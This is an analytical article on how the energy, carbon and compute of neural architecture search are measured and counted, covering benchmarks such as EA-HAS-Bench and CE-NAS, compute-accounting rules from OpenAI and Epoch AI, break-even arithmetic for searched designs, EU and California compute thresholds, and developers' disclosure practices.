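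Counting arithmetic operations is a poor substitute for measuring energy, though it is easier. On Tiny ImageNet, the operation count had a Kendall correlation of 0.40 with training energy. *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (Dos Santos Ferreira, Paleyes and Lawrence, 2026) reports a similar result for small CIFAR-10 networks after training. The energy these networks used to classify images had a correlation of 0.26 with the operation count, −0.12 with the number of weights and 0.79 with running time.

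Dou and colleagues then changed two search methods to maximise

accuracy × (energy ÷ target energy)^−0.07

Using twice the target energy cuts a candidate's score by about 5%, so it needs to be about 5% more accurate to compete. The paper's text gives the energy saved in reaching 97% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as close to 20%, but its table of totals gives 27% for one method and 42% for the other. These savings were calculated by adding up predicted energies, without any new training.

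### The 2025 guidelines

Kocher and colleagues propose three principles for energy benchmarks. Power measurements should be reliable even over a few epochs, because many searches judge candidates on short runs. The search space should include networks that use little of a GPU and networks that use most of it. The benchmark should report energy for the whole machine.

To check the first principle, they trained 500 random architectures from the EA-HAS-Bench space on Tiny ImageNet, using the benchmark's published code and one H100. The energy measured with nvidia-smi had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter over a full training run, but only 0.64 over single epochs. An epoch lasted about 12 seconds and should have given roughly 120 power samples, but in 39% of epochs the code had collected ten or fewer, and the energy readings for those epochs were all too low. Without them the correlation rose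 to 0.95, and reading the sensor directly through NVML gave 0.99.

The fault probably doesn't affect the published EA-HAS-Bench data, because Dou and colleagues describe using NVML, but it would affect anyone who extended the benchmark with the later code. The nvidia-smi readings were also too low overall, with a median error of 8.3 Wh on a median training run of 67 Wh.

EA-HAS-Bench did worse on the other two principles. The networks never used more than about 40% of the H100, so the benchmark gives little information about searches that load such a card fully. They may have made fuller use of the smaller V100s that Dou and colleagues used. The benchmark also leaves out whole-machine energy, counting only the GPU, which was the smaller part of the server's consumption. Kocher and colleagues suggest measuring the rest of the server once, idle and under load, and adding it to the software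 readings. That cut the largest error from CodeCarbon's 10.3% to 8.9%, or to 6.6% with the prime-number calibration. They tested one kind of GPU in one server, and did not check the model that predicts EA-HAS-Bench's energies.

### Does training a CIFAR-10 network take 50 kWh?

EA-HAS-Bench, by Dou and colleagues, opens with the claim that training 10,000 models on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs uses about 500,000 kWh, or 50 kWh per model. The final training of a DARTS network takes 600 epochs and 1.5 GPU-days. At a rated 250 watts, that is 9 kWh, or 15 Wh per epoch, compared with 500 Wh per epoch in the EA-HAS-Bench figure.

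The usual explanations don't account for a factor of 33. The EA-HAS-Bench networks are deliberately small, the V100 is faster than the GTX 1080 Ti used in the DARTS paper, and the measurement covers only the GPU, so it includes no other overhead. A V100 running at its rated 300 watts would take a week to use 50 kWh, or 100 minutes for each pass through 50,000 tiny images. At that power, the paper's total of 707,126 kWh implies that the CIFAR-10 runs alone would have taken about 270 GPU-years.

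The likely cause is a unit error. The measurement code printed in the paper's appendix multiplies seconds by watts and divides by 3,600. That gives watt-hours, and getting to kilowatt-hours takes another division by 1,000. If the results went into the tables labelled as kWh, every energy figure in the paper is 1,000 times too high. This is an inference from the code, but two other measurements support it:

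- The most accurate EC-NAS networks used 0.62 kWh each, with processor, memory and data-centre overhead included. A figure of 50 kWh would be 80 times higher, while 50 Wh fits easily.
- The paper's totals imply an average of 124 "kWh" per Tiny ImageNet run. Kocher and colleagues measured a median of 67 Wh in the same search space on a newer card. Read as watt-hours, the two agree within a factor of two.

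With the correction, 10,000 models take about 500 kWh. The gap with DARTS then reverses, since 0.5 Wh per epoch is 30 times less than DARTS's 15 Wh. This is easier to believe because 0.5 Wh corresponds to 6 to 12 seconds per epoch at 150 to 300 watts, while the much larger DARTS network took over three and a half minutes per epoch on a slower card. The error would not change the benchmark's rankings or percentage savings, because it multiplies every value by the same number, but it does matter to anyone who quotes the 500,000 kWh as the energy used by a search.

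### CE-NAS: the same work at cleaner hours

Emissions depend on when a machine uses electricity as well as how much:

emissions = Σ (energy used in hour t × carbon intensity of the grid in hour t)

A job that uses 100 kWh emits 40 kg of CO2e when the grid emits 0.4 kg per kWh, and 20 kg when it emits 0.2 kg per kWh. Moving the job to the cleaner hours halves its emissions but does not reduce its electricity use.

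A search can score candidates with a supernet, which takes little energy, or train them separately, which takes far more. CE-NAS, by Zhao and colleagues, shifts GPUs towards training when the grid is clean and towards supernet scoring when it is dirty. An earlier version by Zhao and Guo used a fixed rule:

share of GPUs for scoring = (current intensity − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If carbon intensity varies between 200 and 300 g per kWh and is now 275, three quarters of the GPUs score candidates and one quarter train them. CE-NAS replaces this rule with a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Every hour, the network chooses the split based on a forecast of carbon intensity, the remaining carbon budget and the progress of the search. Using forecasts instead of the true intensities lowered the quality of the search by less than 2% in tests with four carbon budgets.

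CE-NAS cut emissions by up to 7.22 times compared with a search that uses the same optimiser but trains every candidate. It came within about 0.4% of that search on hypervolume, a combined measure of accuracy and energy use per prediction.

The sevenfold cut in carbon was simulated, and no electricity was metered. The program looked up training times in an existing benchmark, assumed that the GPUs drew constant power, and applied California's recorded carbon intensity from July 2021. Shifting work to cleaner hours could explain the whole cut only if those hours were seven times cleaner than the baseline's average hour, and a grid rarely changes that much within a few days. Most of the cut probably comes from training fewer candidates, which saves energy as well as carbon.

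Zhao and colleagues also ran a real search on CIFAR-10, though its emissions again come from a recorded trace:

| | GPU-hours, search and final training | CO2 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 50.4 | 15.4 kg | 2.76% |
| CE-NAS | 228.6 | 17.5 kg | 2.16% |

Here CE-NAS used 4.5 times as much GPU time but emitted only 13% more carbon. If the cards drew similar power, it also used about 4.5 times as much electricity, so any saving is in carbon only. The DARTS row covers a single search. The full recipe, with four searches, takes 156 GPU-hours, which is still less than CE-NAS used.

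The carbon column is hard to accept. At 250 watts, the DARTS row works out to 1.2 kg of CO2 per kWh, nearly three times the US average that Patterson and colleagues use. The CE-NAS row works out to 0.3 kg. Timing is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, so the two rows are probably based on different assumptions about power or the grid.

### Metered searches are still rare

No one seems to have published a meter reading for a complete DARTS search. *Growth strategies for arbitrary DAG neural architectures* (Douka, Verbockhaven and colleagues, 2025) lists DARTS at 9 kWh and ENAS at 2.7 kWh, but these figures were calculated by multiplying GPU-days by an assumed 250 watts. The DARTS figure covers only its four first-order searches. Douka and colleagues tracked GPU energy for their own method, which starts with an empty network and adds layers during training. It used about 13 Wh to grow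 a network of roughly 1,500 weights, which is so small that the result is of little use for estimating the energy of a search for image networks.

Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues ran a small search on CIFAR-10, using CodeCarbon to track energy use. The search trained 200 candidates in 61 minutes on one A100, and the best reached 76% accuracy. They report 10.61 kWh for all the paper's experiments combined, but give no separate figure for the search. Their hardware's rated power totals 874 watts, so the search would have used at most about 0.9 kWh.

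To test EA-HAS-Bench, Kocher and colleagues trained 500 random architectures. This amounts to a plain random search and may be the closest thing to a metered full search. The GPU used a median of 67 Wh per architecture, which implies roughly 34 kWh for all 500. The rest of the server drew several times as much power as the one GPU in use.

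## 2018 to 2026: Which runs count as training compute

Even if a project measures the energy of every run, someone has to decide which runs to count toward the finished model. Most published figures for "training compute" cover only the final training run, which produces the released weights. Some add all or part of the earlier experiments, and a few add the energy used to run the finished model.

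This choice can matter more than any measurement error. The table applies five counting rules to the medium-sized Evolved Transformer, the translation model that Google designed by search, using the energy figures of Patterson and colleagues for the final run and the main search:

| What the count covers | Energy |
|---|---|
| The final training run | 30 kWh |
| That run and the main search | about 7,500 kWh |
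| That run, the main search and the test searches before it | about 57,500 kWh |
| That run and an equal share of the main search, if 750 runs use the design | 40 kWh |
| That run and the model's later use, if use takes nine times as much energy as training | 300 kWh |

The team used the test searches to compare versions of its method. The 50 MWh for those searches is a rough estimate from the number of training steps, and the 750 runs and the ninefold use are assumptions for illustration. The largest figure is about 1,900 times the smallest, but each is useful. A team that wants to train the model on its own data needs the 30 kWh figure, while a funder deciding whether to pay for a similar project needs the 57,500 kWh figure.

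### OpenAI counted a search in 2018 and left searches out in 2020

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute behind the largest AI results grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image network, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI set out to count the compute used to train a single model, because it considered that number "most likely to correlate to how powerful our best models are". Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is a quadrillion operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

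Zoph and Le's 2016 search is in the analysis, and OpenAI counted all 12,800 of its networks. It estimated the total in two ways:

50 epochs × 50,000 images × 10 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 × 12,800 networks = 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, or 22 petaflop/s-days

800 GPUs × 28 days × 4.2 teraflops × 0.33 utilisation = 31 petaflop/s-days

The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-add counts as two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

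The search ranks high only because OpenAI added up the compute of thousands of small networks. The 12,800 candidates averaged 0.0017 petaflop/s-days each (22 divided by 12,800), about a third of what AlexNet used. The winning network trained for longer in its final run, but even if that run took 100 times as much compute as a candidate's, it would come to 0.17 petaflop/s-days, less than the 0.25 to 0.30 that OpenAI gives for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from 2015.

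OpenAI had a reason to include architecture search, which its analysis names as one of the new ways to use many chips at once in 2016 and 2017. But the candidates in a search train separately, so their total compute shows how much hardware Google was willing to use and is a poor measure of how big a model it could train. The 300,000-fold figure doesn't depend on the search, because it compares AlexNet with AlphaGo Zero, which used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days by that ratio.

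The figure of 10 billion multiply-adds per image also looks too high. The 15-layer network the search found has 4.2 million weights and no pooling layers or strides, so it applies nearly all of its weights at each of an image's 1,024 pixels, for a total of about 4.3 billion multiply-adds. If the typical candidate was that size and trained on the 45,000 images the search actually used, the search's total compute falls to about 9 petaflop/s-days. The GPUs would then have averaged about 9% of their peak speed over the 28 days, which fits the suspicion that many were idle or that the 28 days covered more than one search.

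Two years later, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* used the opposite rule and counted only the final run of each network. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet had fallen 44-fold since 2012, halving every 16 months. OpenAI points out that architecture searches widen the gap between the final run and the total compute, while some other improvements narrow it by making networks easier to tune.

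The comparison includes EfficientNet, which Google developed through an architecture search. Counting only final runs captures the compute EfficientNet saves but omits the compute used to find it. Its training run, at a 44th of AlexNet's compute, used about 0.00012 petaflop/s-days, so a search the size of Zoph and Le's would use as much compute as 180,000 such runs. Zoph and Le's entry in the 2018 analysis therefore cannot be compared directly with EfficientNet's in the 2020 one, because the first covers a whole search and the second covers a single training run.

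### How Epoch AI's model data treats a search

Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* defines training compute as the compute used in the final training run. Its *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) also counts only the final run. It estimates that cost for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and finds that it grew about threefold a year.

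The data still include some searches. An early public list of training compute gives 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP for Zoph and Le's network with 37.4 million weights. That figure falls between OpenAI's two estimates for the whole search, so it must cover all the candidates. Treating it as the compute for one training run would repeat the mistake journalists made with the five-cars estimate.

Epoch AI's database has grown to 3,731 models. Epoch AI defines the training-compute field as pretraining plus fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose). Its estimation guide, however, puts fine-tuning in a separate column and has no rule for architecture search.

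The database does have a rule for a similar case. If a model builds on an existing network, its training compute includes the compute that went into that network. The database names such a base model for 709 of its models. Each entry is reasonable on its own, but adding them up would count the same base run many times. A search would also be counted many times if every model that used its design included the search's full compute.

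Pretraining Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, took 3.3 million GPU-hours, of which the largest model accounted for 1.72 million. Epoch AI counts only the 1.72 million in its entry for that model. Neither number would include experiments run before pretraining.

Epoch AI also labels its figures by how uncertain they are. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. These ranges cover errors in estimating the compute, but changing which runs are counted can easily shift a figure by more than that.

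Published compute estimates differ even for a single training run with no search. For the big version of the original Transformer, Epoch AI multiplies 25,000 tokens per step by 300,000 steps, by 3 for the forward and backward passes, and by 310 million FLOP per token, which gives 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the same paper is 0.089 petaflop/s-days, or 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP. Patterson and colleagues give 1.61 × 10^19 FLOP, based on the measured speed of the processors. The highest estimate is 2.3 times the lowest, a large difference for one training run but small compared with the factor of 250 between the Evolved Transformer's final run and its search.

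### What development adds to the final run

Strubell and colleagues are best known for their estimate of the Evolved Transformer search, but their 2019 paper also contains a complete record of an ordinary project. In 2018 Strubell's team had built a language model that marks the grammatical role of each word in a sentence. For the paper, they went through the logs of every training job the project had run over 172 days. The project included 123 small grid searches, which try every combination from a short list of settings. The shortest job crashed after three minutes, and the longest ran for nine days.

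| | Training jobs | GPU-hours | Cloud rental | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 120 | $52–$175 | $5 |
| Tuning for a new dataset | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 | $9,870 |

The project used 2,000 times as many GPU-hours as one training run, enough to run about 58 GPUs continuously throughout the period.

The middle row is the relevant one for reuse. Strubell and colleagues estimate that a team would need 24 tuning jobs to move the finished model to a new dataset. Reusing an architecture avoids the search, but the team still has to find a good learning rate and other settings, so reuse takes more than one training run.

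"Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP" puts the emissions at 39 lb for one model and 78,468 lb (35.6 tonnes) for the whole project, which is about 82 MWh at the paper's conversion rate. The same table contains the five-cars figure for the Evolved Transformer search. With the correct workload, and the same average data centre and grid, that search comes to 15.2 tonnes, or about 22 with a more realistic figure for the processors' power. The project's six months of ordinary development by people therefore emitted more than the search that newspapers compared with five cars.

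The comparison is rough because the project ran on Titan X and M40 cards, which are older than the P100s assumed for the search, and because counting the test searches before Google's main search would push the search total above the project's. Still, a search replaces some human trial and error, and its compute use looks high partly because a search paper reports its trials. According to Patterson and colleagues, developers rarely report all the compute used to design a model by hand, so it is impossible to say whether the search used less than the work behind earlier designs.

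A factor of 2,000 would be far too high for a large model. Patterson and colleagues point out that a large language model can take a month to train, so its developers cannot repeat the full run many times. They probably explore on smaller tasks instead. In one automated search that Google published in 2021, exploration used about as much compute as the final training run, so the total was about twice the final run. Patterson and colleagues hoped for a rule of thumb for estimating a project's footprint from its final run. Any such rule would at least have to depend on the size of the model, since the factor was 2,000 for one project and about 2 for another.

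The cost also depends on whether researchers buy or rent their hardware. Strubell and colleagues calculate that buying the hardware for their project, as eight-GPU servers at about $20,000 each, would have cost $145,000 plus electricity, compared with $350,000 for renting GPUs on demand. They could also have reused the servers for later projects. They used this comparison to argue for a publicly funded computing centre that academic researchers could share.

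### One search for many models

Patterson and colleagues object to counting the compute used in a search toward any single model. They argue that researchers run a search once for each combination of problem domain and search space, and that many people then train the resulting model. For example, Google found the Evolved Transformer by searching on a translation task, then used it for language modelling without a new search.

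One comparison likens an architecture search to designing an LED bulb on a supercomputer. Making each bulb corresponds to training a model, and customers lighting their homes correspond to people using it. More efficient bulbs can save many times the energy used by the single simulation.

Luccioni and colleagues agree that large searches are rare partly because developers intend to reuse the results. They compare a search to pretraining a modern language model, which a company also does once so that many others can build on it.

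The analogy works best when a design suits all its later uses, as a bulb suits every socket of the right size. Architectures transfer to new data less reliably. In the transfer tests of 2021 and 2022, the best network for one image dataset could be a poor choice for another. One search can serve many models if "problem domain" means something as broad as translation and language modelling, but few if it means one kind of photograph.

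### How many uses repay a search

Whether a search has paid for itself in energy comes down to a division:

break-even uses = search energy ÷ energy saved per use

Training the big version of the ordinary Transformer takes 40 kWh on eight TPU v2 chips. Training the medium Evolved Transformer takes 30 kWh and reaches slightly better accuracy on the same translation task. The main search used 7,468 kWh, so at a saving of 10 kWh per run, it takes about 750 training runs of this size to save as much energy as the search used.

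The break-even point changes with the hardware. On P100 GPUs in the same data centre, the two training runs use 221 and 185 kWh, a saving of 36 kWh. The search would have used about 35 MWh on those GPUs, so the break-even point is a little under 1,000 runs. Newer chips change only the saving, because the search has already happened. Patterson and colleagues report that the TPU v3 cuts the energy of the two runs by factors of about 1.4 and 1.3. The saving then shrinks to 5 or 6 kWh, and the design needs well over 1,000 runs to break even.

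Hundreds of small translation models would be a lot to train with one design, but with larger models it takes fewer runs to make up for the energy the search used. If the design saves 25%, it makes up for the search's 7.5 MWh once it has replaced 7.5 ÷ 0.25 = 30 MWh of ordinary Transformer training, whether in 750 small runs or as part of one big one. Training Google's chatbot Meena with the Evolved Transformer in December 2019 took 232 MWh and emitted 96 tonnes of CO2e. Patterson and colleagues calculate that the design saved 48.5 tonnes on this one model, about 15 times the 3.2 tonnes that the search had emitted.

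The 48.5-tonne saving looks high because it implies that Meena would have used 50% more energy with the ordinary Transformer, whereas the small translation model needs only 33% more. At 33%, the saving is about 32 tonnes, or ten times the emissions of the search. Adding the test searches raises the emissions of the research to about 25 tonnes, so the saving is only 1.3 to 1.9 times as large. Meena alone still saved more than the research emitted, but by a much smaller margin than a ratio of 15 suggests.

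The argument also depends on the correction to the 2019 estimate. If the search had used 656 MWh, it would have taken five or six models like Meena to save that much energy.

### Who used the design, and who pays for failed searches

Google released the Evolved Transformer's code publicly, but Meena is the only later model for which Patterson and colleagues report a saving from the design. Their table also covers four other large language models that came after the search, Google's T5, GShard and Switch Transformer and OpenAI's GPT-3, but it lists no such saving for any of them. The EfficientNet family of image networks and its relatives for object detection are better candidates for wide reuse, since developers had copied their code more than 4,000 times on GitHub. But a developer can copy the code without training a model, so these copies can't be counted as uses in the break-even formula.

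A search whose design is never used saves no energy later, so the successful designs have to make up for it. If ten groups each run a 7.5 MWh search and only one of the designs is widely used, that design has to save 75 MWh to cover all ten searches. Meena saved about 117 MWh by the estimate of Patterson and colleagues, or 77 MWh at the lower rate. Either figure would be enough, though the lower one only just. If each group also ran 50 MWh of test searches, the total would be about 575 MWh, or roughly five to seven times what Meena saved.

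Such failures are common. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, searched architectures were worse on average than random ones in 13 of 40 cases, and nobody has a reason to train those designs again. The energy reported for a published model doesn't include other people's unsuccessful searches. Estimates of the return on architecture search that are based on a famous success are therefore too high for the field as a whole.

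Crediting the Evolved Transformer with its saving over the ordinary Transformer assumes that nobody would have found an equally good design with less compute. Tests by So and colleagues give this some support, since their search did much better when it started from the Transformer than when it started from random designs. The tests do not show how far a person could have got with the same compute by making small changes to the Transformer.

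### Counting the energy of use

A trained model goes on using energy every time somebody runs it. Patterson and colleagues write the whole footprint as

footprint = (training energy + number of queries × energy per query) × CO2e per kWh

Nvidia estimated in 2019 that running models made up 80% to 90% of the machine learning workload, and Amazon claimed 90% for its cloud. Both companies sell hardware or computing time for running models, but OpenAI also says that most of the cost of any successful system comes from running it.

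If a model uses 10 units of energy in training and 90 in use, a design that doubles the training energy but cuts the energy of use by 20% lowers the total from 100 units to 20 + 72 = 92. This favours searches for networks that use little energy to run, such as the small version of NASNet for phones. Suppose a search that uses 7.5 MWh finds a network that needs 0.1 watt-hours less per query than the best existing one. After 75 million queries, the network has saved as much energy as the search used. A popular service could reach that number quickly, but a research model never would.

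Dividing compute or energy among enough users can make almost any amount look negligible. Patterson and colleagues divide the 24 MWh that Google used to train GShard, a translation model, among the 2 billion people who could use it. They conclude that each person's share causes less CO2 than one text message. The 2 billion is the number of people who speak the languages the model covers, so it is an upper limit on the number of users. Dividing a search's compute or energy among the models that use its design has a similar problem, because nobody knows how many models will use the design when it is published. Each model's share starts at the full amount and falls as more models use the design, so an early estimate can only be a forecast.

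### Legal thresholds

Lawmakers now use training compute to decide which models need extra rules, so they too have had to define it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. According to the Act's preamble, this total includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

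That wording could include or exclude an architecture search. A search is meant to improve the model, so it fits the general description. But pre-training and fine-tuning change the model's own weights, and synthetic data is used in that training, whereas most searches discard their weights and keep only the design. The case for counting a search is clearer when the final model starts from the weights of a supernet, as in the method of Lu and colleagues, because training the supernet is then a form of pre-training.

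California's 2025 law on frontier models has a higher threshold, 10^26 FLOP, and a narrower description of what counts toward it. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. That list does not include a search that finishes before the original run begins and contributes only a design.

Counting development compute would not push any model from the searches of 2016 to 2018 over either threshold. The Evolved Transformer search used 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.03% of the EU threshold of 10^25, and Zoph and Le's search used about the same or a little less. Development compute could matter for a large language model just below a threshold. If exploration takes as much compute as the final run, as in the 2021 Google search, a model with a final run of 6 × 10^24 FLOP reaches 1.2 × 10^25 when exploration is counted, which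 puts it over the EU threshold.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can apply any of these rules only if developers publish enough information. Luccioni and colleagues checked this for 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and the first quarter of 2025, using Epoch AI's data and the documents that came with each model. They sorted the models into three groups:

- Direct disclosure means that the developers reported energy use or emissions, whether they measured them or estimated them from the hardware's rated power.
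- Indirect disclosure means that they published the training compute or released the weights, so that others can make an estimate.
- No disclosure means that neither was possible.

From 2010 to 2018, nobody reported energy or emissions directly, and 17% of the models came with enough information to estimate them indirectly. Both kinds of disclosure became more common from 2019, when researchers began to write about the environmental impact of training and more developers released their weights. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as companies began to treat their models as commercial products. By early 2025, most new models came with no disclosure.

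Disclosure is no better for the most-used models. Luccioni and colleagues looked at the 20 most-used language models in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came with direct figures. Three others, two from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, allowed an indirect estimate. Models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, and Llama handled 2%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who choose among models, so the shares may differ for the general public.

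A company can report the energy of one final run, leave out the experiments before it, and still count as disclosing directly, which is the most open category. Strubell and colleagues went further in 2019, asking that papers include tuning information and give training time in a unit that doesn't depend on the hardware.

Patterson and colleagues argue for starting with the final run because other researchers could repeat it and check the figure, whereas nobody can verify a paper's claims about its preliminary experiments. In 2021 Google was building an internal tool to record the steps of each training project, and its developers planned to add energy use. The tool would give Google the kind of record that Strubell's team had to piece together from old job files, but outsiders would see it only if Google published it.
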